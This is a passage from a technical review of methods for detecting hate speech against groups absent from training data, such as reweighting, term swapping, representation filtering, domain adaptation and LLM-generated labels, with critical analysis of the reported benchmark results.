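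Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, used a related objective to reduce stereotypes in BERT-type models. Their method sorts sentences into groups automatically and trains on the largest losses within those groups. It also gives extra weight to rare categories of bias, which requires knowing whether each sentence concerns gender, race, religion or something else. After training on sentences about gender, race and religion, BERT preferred the stereotypical option over the anti-stereotypical one in 52.3% of cases, compared with 59.2% after ordinary training. An unbiased model would score 50%.

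The models in that experiment predicted hidden words and did not classify comments, and the training sentences covered all three categories. The comparison with group DRO is also doubtful, because the formula Gandhi and colleagues give for it multiplies each group's average loss by the group's share of the batch. These products add up to the ordinary average loss, not a worst-case loss.

Just Train Twice avoids group labels. The developer trains one classifier, then trains a second that counts the training comments the first got wrong several times. In the invented example, a first classifier that relies on the link between Muslims and hate would wrongly flag many of the 400 harmless comments about Muslims, and the second round would give those comments more weight. It would also give more weight to comments that annotators labelled incorrectly, which is a likely drawback for toxicity data.

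*Leveraging Prototypical Representations for Mitigating Social Bias without Demographic Information* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2024) tests this method with BERT on two tasks. When predicting occupations from biographies, the gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 14.7 to 14.2 points, and accuracy fell by about 2 points. When classifying the sentiment of tweets, the gap between African American English and Standard American English fell from 25.3 to 23.7 points. Both reductions in the gap are within the variation between runs. The training data included all of the groups.

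### Twenty algorithms on twelve datasets

In 2023, Yang and colleagues compared methods of this kind on a much larger scale, testing 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, general text and medical data. They trained more than 10,000 models. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, chose the best one and repeated it with three random seeds. In their main comparison, the algorithms had no group labels for training or for choosing settings, so methods that normally balance groups balanced the class labels instead.

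The algorithms raised worst-group accuracy when the training data contained a shortcut or had few examples of one label. To see where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues separately balanced the network layers that build the representation and the output layer that classifies it. The table shows the average change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, relative to ordinary training.

| Balanced part | Shortcut | Rare attribute | Rare label | Unseen attribute |
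|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Output layer | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

Changing only the output layer was enough to weaken a shortcut, presumably because the representation already contained the features that determine the correct label. Neither change helped when an attribute was missing from training.

All three datasets behind the last column consist of images. ImageNetBG shows objects on altered backgrounds, NICO++ shows them in varied surroundings, and Living17 comes from the BREEDS benchmark, which leaves out some kinds of animal. Civil Comments belongs in a different category because its groups all appear in training. The worst-group accuracies for a selection of methods were:

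| Method | Civil Comments (seen groups) | ImageNetBG | NICO++ | Living17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.2 | 76.8 | 35.0 | 27.7 |
| Reweighting | 59.3 | 76.8 | 25.0 | 27.7 |
| Reweighting, milder weights | 68.6 | 76.8 | 32.8 | 27.7 |
| Resampling | 61.0 | 77.7 | 30.6 | 31.4 |
| Group DRO | 61.5 | 76.4 | 31.1 | 31.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 51.0 | 77.0 | 30.6 | 28.3 |
| Output layer retrained on balanced data | 67.8 | 78.2 | 33.3 | 31.1 |

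On Civil Comments, milder weights and a retrained output layer each raised the score by about 5 points, while full reweighting lowered it by 4 and Just Train Twice lowered it by 12. Even for seen groups, whether balancing helps depends on the method. On the image datasets, several methods gained 3 or 4 points on Living17 but did worse on NICO++, where results for ordinary training varied by about 4 points between runs.

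The image results are weaker evidence against balancing than the figure of −0.4 suggests. Yang and colleagues class ImageNetBG and Living17 as having balanced labels, and neither dataset has group labels. Weighting the labels therefore changes nothing, which would explain why both versions of reweighting score exactly the same as ordinary training on these datasets. The benchmark shows that balancing labels does not prepare a model for new attributes. A developer might instead equalise the share of hateful comments among those about women, Muslims and Jewish people, then test the classifier on comments about disabled people, and the benchmark leaves open what would happen in that case.

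Yang and colleagues also compared rules for deciding when to stop training, using six datasets with no unseen attributes. When they stopped at the highest accuracy on the label the model classified less accurately, worst-group accuracy was on average 1.8 points below the best possible choice. When they stopped at the highest overall accuracy, it was 15.0 points below. The first rule needs no information about groups, so a developer without group labels could use it when a group is missing, though whether it helps in that case is unknown.

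Models with higher worst-group accuracy also tended to have lower worst-case precision. In hate speech detection, catching more attacks on the worst-served group could therefore mean that a larger share of the flags are wrong.

Pretraining on larger and more varied datasets consistently raised worst-group accuracy on images. This fits the argument that a model's knowledge of a missing group comes mainly from pretraining. On text, Yang and colleagues found that the basic version of BERT was already competitive with the other language models they tried.

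### Looking for features that stay reliable

Invariant risk minimisation starts from data divided into parts, called environments, such as comments from different forums. If a feature predicts toxicity strongly in one forum and weakly in another, it is probably a shortcut. The method penalises classifiers that rely on such features:

minimise over Φ: Σ over e of [R_e(Φ) + λ × ‖∇_w R_e(w × Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1

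Φ is the classifier's score before its conversion to a probability, R_e is the average loss in environment e, and w scales the score up or down. If rescaling the score would reduce the loss in an environment, the gradient there is not zero and the penalty applies. A shortcut that is stronger in one forum than in another would need a different scale in each, so the classifier can avoid the penalty only by relying less on the shortcut. The setting λ controls the size of the penalty.

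In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020), Adragna, Creager and colleagues applied the method to Civil Comments, with a separate experiment for each of four groups. In every environment, half of the comments were toxic and half were about the group. In the two training environments, 80% and 90% of the toxic comments were about the group, but in the test environment only 10% were, which reversed the link between the group and toxicity. They trained a linear classifier on comment vectors from a pretrained model. The table shows its accuracy in percent.

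| Group | Same link, ordinary | Same link, invariant | Reversed link, ordinary | Reversed link, invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 85.3 | 80.6 | 48.2 | 58.1 |
| Muslims | 84.7 | 81.1 | 48.6 | 57.0 |
| LGBTQ people | 84.4 | 78.7 | 55.7 | 60.5 |
| Neurodiverse people | 83.0 | 80.3 | 63.0 | 62.5 |

Invariant training raised accuracy on the reversed data by 5 to 10 points for three of the groups but did not raise it for neurodiverse people. The gap in error rates between comments about Black people and other comments fell from 50 to 30 points. But the researchers estimated that a classifier that ignored the group could reach 80% accuracy, so the method missed most of the possible gain. They also chose the settings partly by accuracy on the reversed data, which a developer would not have.

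Judging by a further experiment, the classifier probably used comment length instead of the group. When Adragna and colleagues represented each comment by the sum of its word vectors, invariant training reached 62% accuracy on the reversed data. When they used the average, which hides length, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Length may predict toxicity on a news site in every environment the researchers built, but it does not make a comment toxic, and it would be of little use on a platform that keeps all posts short.

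The experiment tested each classifier on the group whose link with toxicity it had seen in training. A group absent from training has no link that could vary between environments, so the method could help only indirectly, by making the classifier rely less on identity terms in general. The result for length shows that a classifier can do this without getting better at recognising abuse. No later study appears to have repeated the toxicity test with a group left out of training.

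### Swapping identity terms

A developer can also balance the text by rewriting it. If a toxic comment is about white people, a program makes copies about Black and Asian people and keeps the label. Each group then appears in the same contexts, so its name no longer predicts the label.

Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, tested this on Civil Comments with BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT by swapping terms within gender, race and religion. For RoBERTa, the gap in false negative rates between religious groups fell from 16.0 points to 0.3, and the gap between men and women fell from 3.2 points to 0.9, but the gap between racial groups grew from 1.1 points to 3.8. Overall AUC rose from 0.851 to 0.873.

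Two features of the experiment favour the method. Swapping enlarged the training set from about 160,000 comments to 382,212, so part of the rise in AUC may come from the amount of data. The researchers also built the test set with the same swapping procedure, so a classifier trained on swapped comments was tested on the same kind of text.

Equalising only the share of toxic comments was less successful. Elsafoury and colleagues added reworded toxic comments until each group had a similar share, and RoBERTa's AUC fell to 0.842. Its gap in false negatives shrank for gender and religion but not for race. They attribute this to the share of toxic comments rising to about half for every group, which made the classifiers flag more harmless comments. Zhang and colleagues avoided that problem by keeping the overall share of toxic comments the same.

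Swapping demographic terms with simple word lists causes errors. For example, one standard tool changes "her friends cheek" in "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek" to "him friends cheek". To avoid such errors, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) paid people to rewrite 98,583 passages and trained a language model on the results, as described in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*. Given a passage, a word and a new gender, age or race group, the model changes the word and everything that depends on it, such as pronouns and names.

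They used the model to rewrite the fine-tuning data for several general language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, and measured the share of predictions that changed when the model rewrote the test texts. Fine-tuning on rewritten data lowered that share from 4.3% to 3.5% on average, and accuracy fell by less than 1 point. On the smallest dataset, the share stayed the same or rose. None of the tasks was toxicity detection, and the same model again rewrote both the training and the test texts.

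Qian and colleagues also pretrained a version of RoBERTa on rewritten text. After ordinary fine-tuning, 3.6% of its predictions changed, compared with 4.7% for the original RoBERTa. Rewriting the pretraining text could matter more for a missing group than rewriting the fine-tuning text, because the group appears only in the pretraining text. It also takes far more computation, and the rewriting model would have to cover the group.

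Neither study held out a group. In the closest test on text, Calabrese and colleagues broke up fixed pairs of targets and insults. The gains on new targets were small, but they were in the direction expected from the argument for balancing.

Unlike weighting, swapping can add comments about a missing group. A developer who expects comments about disabled people could copy labelled comments about immigrants and change the target. Disabled people would then be a seen group, although nobody had collected or labelled a comment about them. However, the developer has to know the group's name in advance. The only abuse in the copies would also be the kinds people direct at immigrants, so none would accuse anyone of faking a disability. Some swaps also produce nonsense, such as Zhang and colleagues' example, "He gives birth".

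### Removing group information

The last approach changes the network's internal representation so that it no longer reveals which group a text is about. One common procedure, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to predict the group from the representation x. If v is the direction that this classifier uses, the program removes it:

x′ = x − [(v·x) / (v·v)] × v

It then trains a new classifier on x′, removes the direction that classifier finds, and repeats. The procedure requires texts with group labels, often many of them. Iskander and colleagues compared it and two similar methods with their own, which needs no labelled texts. Those three methods did better only when they had about 1,000 labelled tweets or 100,000 labelled biographies.

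Their method works from descriptions, such as "This is a biography about a male" and a matching sentence about a female. For each training text, the program calculates how similar its representation is to each description and converts the two similarities to probabilities. The training loss is then:

loss = classification loss + λ × KL(similarity probabilities, equal probabilities)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the text is equally similar to both descriptions. With BERT, the gap between men and women in occupation prediction fell from 14.7 to 12.3 points, and accuracy fell by about 1 point. Iskander and colleagues tested only groups that appeared in training.

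When Elsafoury and colleagues removed the directions for gender, race or religion after fine-tuning, AUC dropped to about 0.5, no better than guessing. Error rates were then often similar across groups, but only because the classifiers could no longer detect toxicity. Removing them before fine-tuning barely changed AUC and did not consistently make error rates more even, much as Steed and colleagues had found.

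#### When removal creates new errors

A more basic objection is that group information may be tied to information the classifier needs. In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) distinguish two goals for removing group information. Full removal gives the representation the same distribution for every group. Removal within each label requires this only among texts with the same correct label, so the representations of hateful comments should have the same distribution whichever group they are about, and so should those of harmless comments.

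After full removal, a classifier flags the same share of every group's comments. That forces errors if the true shares differ:

error on group A + error on group B ≥ |hateful share of A − hateful share of B|

The share of a group's comments that the classifier flags can differ from the share that is hateful by at most its error rate on that group. If it flags the same share of comments about both groups, the two hateful shares can therefore differ by at most the sum of the two error rates. In the invented fine-tuning text, 80% of comments about Muslims and 17% of those about women are hateful, so equal flagging would make the two error rates add up to at least 63%. In the queue of reported comments, where half of the comments about each group are hateful, the bound is zero, but training enforces equal flagging on the fine-tuning text.

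Parikh and colleagues tested both goals on five tables of personal data and two chest X-ray tasks, after removing half of the positive cases from the group that had fewer. On the Dutch table, full removal lowered AUC from 0.90 to 0.71 and raised the gap in error rates between groups from 0.05 to 0.31. Removal within each label gave an AUC of 0.89 and a gap of 0.03. Full removal widened the gap on four of the five tables but narrowed it on the fifth and on both X-ray tasks, where it hardly affected AUC. No method removed the information completely, and the researchers suspect that some of the benefits reported in earlier work came from this incomplete removal.

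None of these data are text, and the analysis assumes that every group has some examples, but it is still relevant to the argument for balancing. A developer who wants the classifier to ignore identity terms should remove group information within each label, which requires knowing both the group and the correct label for each comment. The invented example has no labelled comments about disabled people. Removing all group information requires knowing only the group, so a developer could do it with unlabelled comments about disabled people, but unlike removal within each label, it can create new errors.

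## Do methods designed for new groups work?

Methods designed for new groups have raised F1 on those groups by about 2 to 5 points on average, and part of that gain comes from ordinary balancing. They all need some information about the new group, such as its name or unlabelled comments about it. Labelling a few hundred comments may help more, especially when combined with labels from a large language model, but the closest experiment on labelling moved classifiers between datasets rather than between groups.

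### Learning from unlabelled comments

A platform can usually collect comments about a new group long before anyone labels them. In *Improving Generalization of Hate Speech Detection Systems to Novel Target Groups* (2022), Ludwig, Dolos and colleagues tested three ways to use such comments. They split HateXplain into posts about race, religion and sexual orientation, and dropped every post that fell into more than one category. They then trained a classifier to sort posts into normal, offensive and hate speech, using labelled posts from one category and unlabelled posts from a second, and tested it on the second.

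*MixUp* trains the network on blends of two posts. The program draws a number α between 0 and 1 and mixes the posts' internal representations, h, and their labels, y, in the same proportion:

h_mix = α × h₁ + (1 − α) × h₂

y_mix = α × y₁ + (1 − α) × y₂

If α is 0.7, a blend of a hate speech post and a normal post gets the label "70% hate speech, 30% normal". For unlabelled posts, the program uses the network's current predictions as labels.

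*Adversarial alignment* adds a second network, the discriminator, which guesses whether a post comes from the labelled or the unlabelled category. If e(x) is the representation of post x and D is the discriminator's estimated probability that the post is from the labelled category, the two networks compete over this quantity:

average of log D(e(x)) over labelled posts + average of log(1 − D(e(x))) over unlabelled posts

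Training adjusts the discriminator to better predict whether a post is about race or religion, and adjusts the main network to make that prediction less accurate. If the main network succeeds, posts about race and religion have similar representations, so a rule learned on one category may work on the other. The theory of these methods shows that the rule may also fail, because hateful posts about one group can have similar representations to harmless posts about another.

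*Curriculum labelling* uses the classifier's own predictions as training labels. The classifier trains on the labelled posts, predicts labels for the unlabelled ones, and adds the highest-confidence fifth of those predictions to the training data. It then retrains from scratch, adds the top two fifths, and so on until it has added every post. It ranks the predictions separately for each label so that the most common label does not crowd out the others.

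Ludwig and colleagues improved the training set in two simple ways before applying any of the three methods. They translated each post into German, French or Spanish and back to get reworded copies, and they sampled posts with each label equally often. The table shows macro-averaged F1 over all pairs of categories.

| Training | Labelled category | New category |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.483 | 0.450 |
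| Reworded copies | 0.490 | 0.455 |
| Reworded copies, balanced labels | 0.513 | 0.475 |
| The same, with MixUp | 0.510 | 0.476 |
| The same, with adversarial alignment | 0.517 | 0.496 |
| The same, with curriculum labelling | 0.525 | 0.498 |

About half the total gain on the new category came from the copies and the balancing, which use no text about that category. MixUp added almost nothing, and the other two methods added about 2 points. For the hate speech label alone, copies and balancing raised F1 from 0.618 to 0.683, and curriculum labelling raised it only to 0.692.

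Those last 2 points did not depend entirely on text about the new category, because more than half of that gain carried over to the third category, which had no labelled or unlabelled posts in training. When Ludwig and colleagues tested each classifier on this third category, adversarial alignment scored 0.487 and curriculum labelling 0.488, compared with 0.475 for balancing alone.

The number of posts mattered more than the choice of method. Race had the most labelled posts and sexual orientation the fewest. With copies and balancing, the model trained on race did better on posts about religion and sexual orientation than the models trained on those categories. It scored 0.52 on religion, compared with 0.50 for the religion model, and 0.51 on sexual orientation, compared with 0.46 for the sexual orientation model. The pattern was similar for unlabelled posts, where adversarial alignment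 added 4 to 6 points when the new category was race but at most 2 points otherwise.

In one case, the transfer from race to religion, curriculum labelling lowered F1 from 0.52 to 0.51. In one example, that classifier treated the phrase "hate jews" as evidence against hate speech. Ludwig and colleagues attribute this to wrong predictions that the classifier then learned from as if they were correct. No method was best for every pair of categories, and a developer without labels cannot tell which one has failed.

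The classifier was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that processes text in sequence. It had no pretraining, so all its information about religion and sexual orientation came from the posts in the experiment. A pretrained model has already learned some of what the unlabelled posts provide, so the gains could be smaller for it.

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Hate Speech Detection Using a Data Augmentation Approach* (2021) describes a program that creates training examples by collecting hate terms from unlabelled text in the new setting and inserting them into templates taken from known hateful sentences. This could add insults specific to a new group, which swapping identity terms leaves out. It works only for hate that fits such a template, so it would probably miss a hint that someone is faking a disability.

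### Adding a list of insults

In *Tad*, Xi and Singh (2024) ran a similar test on BERT, HateBERT and six other models. They also used HateXplain, but trained the models on two of three categories (ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation) and tested them on the third. Their method, also called Tad, has three parts.

The first is HurtLex, a list of 6,287 offensive, aggressive or hateful English words. During training, the program adds this term to the loss:

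−Σ |c_i| × z_i

Here c_i is the attention the network gives to word i, and z_i is 1 if the word is on the list and 0 otherwise. The loss falls when the network attends to listed words, even if they never occur in hateful training posts. The second part learns a vector for each training category and uses it to pick out the words that matter most for that category. The third part, a discriminator, estimates whether a post resembles the training categories, and the program uses these estimates to combine the separate category predictions into one.

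Xi and Singh report that macro-averaged F1 rose by an average of 2.4 points across the eight models, and by 8.1 points at most. The table shows results for two of the pretrained models, along with their scores when trained on the tested category itself.

| Model | Category tested | Trained on the other two | The same, with Tad | Trained on this category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ethnicity | 0.547 | 0.581 | 0.653 |
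| BERT | Religion | 0.501 | 0.525 | 0.635 |
| BERT | Sexual orientation | 0.454 | 0.514 | 0.566 |
| HateBERT | Ethnicity | 0.557 | 0.563 | 0.694 |
| HateBERT | Religion | 0.522 | 0.545 | 0.616 |
| HateBERT | Sexual orientation | 0.480 | 0.520 | 0.607 |

For BERT, Tad closed between a fifth and a half of the gap to a model trained on the right category. For HateBERT, which had already been trained on a million abusive Reddit posts, it closed less than a third. The size of the gap is uncertain because the scores in the last column come from small test sets. The religion test set had about 95 posts, so chance alone could move its score by roughly 10 points.

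The new category was not completely unseen in this experiment, because Xi and Singh used 20% of its posts (about 190 for religion and 780 for ethnicity) to tune the models. Results generally improved when they increased that share. The categories also overlap in substance, since Jews and Arabs are counted as ethnic groups and Muslims as a religious group.

The full Tad method raised HateBERT's F1 on sexual orientation by 4.0 points. Of its three parts, the discriminator alone raised F1 by 3.4 points, the word list alone by 3.0 and the category vectors alone by 1.2. Giving the word list, HurtLex, too much weight reduced performance for all three categories. The list includes words like "idiot", which people use in many posts that are rude but not hateful.

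### A filter built from the group's name

GetFair, the method that Chen and colleagues tested on held-out groups, needs the new group's name but no comments about the group. Like the methods in the previous section that remove group information, it filters the representation of a post.

Earlier methods learn a fixed filter for this, which may not suit a group missing from training. GetFair instead trains a *hypernetwork*, a network whose output is the weights of another network. It works as follows:

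1. BERT turns the post into a list of numbers, s.
2. The program looks up the group's name in GloVe, a public table of word vectors. If the name has several words, it averages their vectors.
3. The hypernetwork turns that vector into the weights of a filter, f.
4. The filter turns s into a new representation, f(s), and the classifier labels the post from f(s).

If a post mentions several groups, the program averages the weights of their filters and applies the result once.

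As in adversarial alignment, a discriminator tries to guess the group from the filtered representation, and training rewards the filter for misleading it. The whole loss for the filter and the classifier is:

classification loss + μ × alignment loss + γ × imitation loss − λ × discriminator loss

The alignment loss is what should make the method work for new names. For every pair of training groups, it compares the similarity of their word vectors, t, with the similarity of their filter weights, Θ:

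(cos(t₁, t₂) − cos(Θ₁, Θ₂))²

If "Sikh" and "Muslim" have similar vectors, their filters should be similar too, even if no training post mentions Sikhs. The imitation loss keeps the predictions from f(s) and s close, so that the filter does not remove evidence of hate.

#### Results on the held-out groups

Chen and colleagues compared GetFair with five other methods for reducing bias, all built on BERT. They ran two hold-out tests on Civil Comments and two on Measuring Hate Speech. About half of the posts in every test set are hateful, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

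The reported results include accuracy, F1 and equality differences, but not separate error rates for hateful and harmless posts, which can be calculated from the other figures. The test on age and disability has 277 hateful posts and 282 harmless ones, so an accuracy of 70.7% means about 164 errors. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + errors), where TP is the number of hateful posts caught. An F1 of 0.730 therefore means about 222 were caught, leaving about 55 missed and 109 harmless posts wrongly flagged. The table gives the results of the same calculation for all four tests.

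| Held-out groups | GetFair accuracy | Best other method | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims and white people | 73.7% | 68.9% | 23% | 30% |
| Women and Black people | 77.8% | 71.0% | 20% | 25% |
| Religion and sexuality | 71.1% | 70.5% | 13% | 44% |
| Age and disability | 70.7% | 70.6% | 39% | 20% |

GetFair was clearly more accurate than the other methods on Civil Comments (the first two rows). On Measuring Hate Speech, it nearly tied with the best of them. The last test has only 559 posts, so its accuracy figures have a margin of error of about 4 points.

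GetFair's low equality differences do not reflect these errors. In the test on age and disability, the difference for false positives was 0.002 because the classifier flagged about 39% of the harmless posts in each category.

LWBC, the rival method mentioned earlier that had the lowest equality differences and an accuracy of 50%, is a more extreme case. It gives extra weight to training examples that a committee of classifiers tends to misclassify. By the same calculation as above, it flagged about 99% of posts in the test on religion and sexuality.

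#### Did the filter help?

Chen and colleagues compare GetFair with five other methods for reducing bias, but they give no results for an ordinary BERT classifier fine-tuned on the same posts. Methods of this kind often lower accuracy, so without those results we can't tell whether GetFair improved on ordinary BERT or only lowered accuracy less than the other methods did.

The experiments that removed parts of GetFair don't fill the gap, because every version still has a filter. The table shows F1 and the combined equality difference for the first test on each dataset. A lower difference means error rates are more even across groups.

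| Version | Civil Comments, F1 | Civil Comments, difference | Measuring Hate Speech, F1 | Measuring Hate Speech, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.726 | 0.004 | 0.659 | 0.006 |
| No imitation loss | 0.719 | 0.019 | 0.644 | 0.005 |
| No alignment loss | 0.718 | 0.043 | 0.671 | 0.015 |
| Groups filtered separately, results averaged | 0.385 | 0.028 | 0.487 | 0.008 |

The alignment loss made errors more even between the two new groups but hardly changed F1. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa, a better pretrained model, improved detection for these held-out groups more than either of the two extra losses did. It raised F1 from 0.659 to 0.786 on Measuring Hate Speech and from 0.726 to 0.750 on Civil Comments.

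GetFair also needs labels for which groups a post is about before it can choose a filter. In the experiments, human annotators had supplied those labels for the test posts. A platform would need a word list or another classifier to identify the groups, and that classifier would have the same problem with new groups. An attack that never names its target would get the wrong filter or none. GloVe dates from 2014, so it may have no useful vector for a name that people began using later.

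No later study appears to have repeated the GetFair tests with an ordinary classifier for comparison, or with a larger language model.

### Does training against one bias reduce others?

A large language model might learn a general habit from examples about one group and apply it to other groups. Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, tested this with procedures that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. In one, the model identifies a stereotype, explains why it is unfair, and replaces it with a judgement about the individual. In another, it imagines the situation of the person being discussed.

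The researchers had Llama-3.3-70B write thousands of stereotyped statements and work through the steps for each one. They fine-tuned models on 500 of these examples at a time and 100 ordinary instructions. In some versions, the model also revised its first answer by following the steps.

In one test of transfer, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B only on examples about gender, then measured its bias on other characteristics. All five procedures reduced that bias. Their paper describes the largest reduction as both 14.8% and 14.8 percentage points. If a model's bias score started at 20, the first would leave it at 17.0 and the second at 5.2.

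The result is weak evidence about hate speech classifiers because the bias score measures how far a model's results are from those of an unbiased model on tests such as choosing between a stereotyped sentence and an alternative. A model can avoid stereotypes in its own answers and still fail to recognise one in a comment about disabled people. Raj and colleagues note that the model may only have become better at producing output that scores well on these tests.

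The gender examples may also explain only part of the reduction in bias. In the main experiments, fine-tuning alone reduced bias modestly, and most of the reduction came from revision. The revision instructions refer to stereotypes in general, so a model can apply them to religion or age without having learned anything from the gender examples.

### Labelling a few hundred comments

A developer could instead pay people to label comments about the new group. This makes it a seen group, so the question is how many labels the developer needs to outperform the methods that use none.

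Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, come closest to measuring this. They fine-tuned BERT on one of three hate speech datasets and adapted it to another, for all six ordered pairs. The datasets were HatEval (hate against women and immigrants), HateXplain, and Davidson (a collection of tweets). For each pair, they compared labels from BERT itself, a prompted Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, and people.

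To get labels from Llama, they asked it in ten different wordings whether each post was hateful, then averaged the ten probabilities. They fine-tuned BERT only on posts where the average was at least 85% for one answer. The table shows the average AUC on the new dataset. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Method | Human labels from the new dataset | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, no adaptation | 0 | 0.672 |
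| BERT, trained on its own confident labels | 0 | 0.647 |
| BERT, trained on Llama's confident labels | 0 | 0.861 |
| Llama, used directly | 0 | 0.874 |
| BERT, trained on labels from a model and from people | 2,000 | 0.914 |

Training BERT on its own labels made it worse, although a similar technique, curriculum labelling, had helped in experiments by Ludwig and colleagues. The datasets differ from each other more than the groups within HateXplain do, so BERT probably began with more wrong labels and learned from them. Llama's labels avoid this problem because they draw on Llama's much broader training.

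Human labels helped most when BERT also learned from Llama's labels. This combination needed 200 to 800 human labels, depending on the pair of datasets, to beat the best method that used none. With human labels alone, BERT still did worse than that method in most pairs, even after 2,000 labels. The choice of which posts people labelled mattered less than whether Llama's labels were added.

These figures are somewhat optimistic. The 0.914 is an average over the best combination for each pair of datasets, which Shubeli and colleagues chose by its results on the test data. They also removed many posts that annotators considered offensive but not hateful, which are among the hardest to classify. More importantly, the platform, the annotation rules and the mix of groups all change between datasets. A few hundred human labels may partly teach BERT what the new dataset's annotators mean by "hateful",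 which would not be necessary for a new group on the same platform.

Llama's labels for a new group could also be systematically wrong. Prompted models have missed far more abuse in some demographic categories than in others, and a BERT classifier trained on their labels would learn to make the same errors. Manually checking the posts that Llama is unsure about would not fix this. If Llama confidently labels a coded attack on disabled people as harmless, nobody checks the label, and the attack enters the training data as a harmless post. Manually checking a random sample of posts would catch some of these errors.

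#### Labelled examples written by a model

A developer can also have a language model write the comments. In *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, Casula and Tonelli (2024) started with 1,000 labelled posts from Measuring Hate Speech and added about 30,000 artificial ones. F1 rose by more than 10% for posts about origin, religion and disability. Altering existing posts with simple methods often worked better than generating new ones, and combining the two tended to work best.

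The groups in that study were rare but not absent, and the filtering step would cause problems for an absent group. To remove mislabeled artificial posts, Casula and Tonelli trained a classifier on the original 1,000 posts and kept only the artificial posts whose labels matched its predictions. If the original posts contain no attacks on disabled people, that classifier may label such attacks harmless, and the filter would then discard the examples most needed to train the new classifier.

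For their *PersonaHate* project, Zhang and colleagues used newer models to write 540 posts on six emerging topics, including hate against Asian people during the pandemic and hostility towards older people, and used other models to label them. After fine-tuning on these posts, Llama-3.1-8B's F1 on a separate benchmark for the six topics rose from 61.0 to 76.7 overall and from 49.8 to 68.5 on posts about age. Two smaller classifiers already trained on other hate speech data gained 7 and 12 points overall.

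This is the most encouraging result for a group without human labels, but the experiment lacks a control. Fine-tuning on 540 posts about other topics might also have helped, especially for Llama, which had no earlier hate speech fine-tuning. Four of the six topics, such as masks and vaccines, are not demographic groups. The models' own labels may be less reliable for age. When prompted, GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 85.5 on anti-Asian hate but only 52.1 on hate about age.

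Fine-tuning on examples about the new group alone improves results less than fine-tuning on a broad set. Zhang and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, used a small Qwen model and 12 groups on which it did badly. The model's average F1 on those groups rose from 28.1 to 55.6 with posts about the tested group alone, and to 79.9 with posts about all 34 groups. For physically disabled people, the scores were 9.8, 57.0 and 75.5. A developer should therefore add the new examples to the existing fine-tuning text instead of training on them alone.

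No published study appears to have increased the number of human labels for one demographic group step by step while keeping the dataset the same. Such an experiment could directly compare adding labels with using adversarial alignment, Tad and GetFair.

Developers also need human labels to measure the errors, and none of these methods can replace them for that. Suppose people label 300 comments about disabled people, half of them hateful, and the developer keeps them all for testing. If the classifier misses 30% of the hateful comments, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell a false negative rate of 30% from one of 15%, and to show whether a method for new groups has helped or made things worse.
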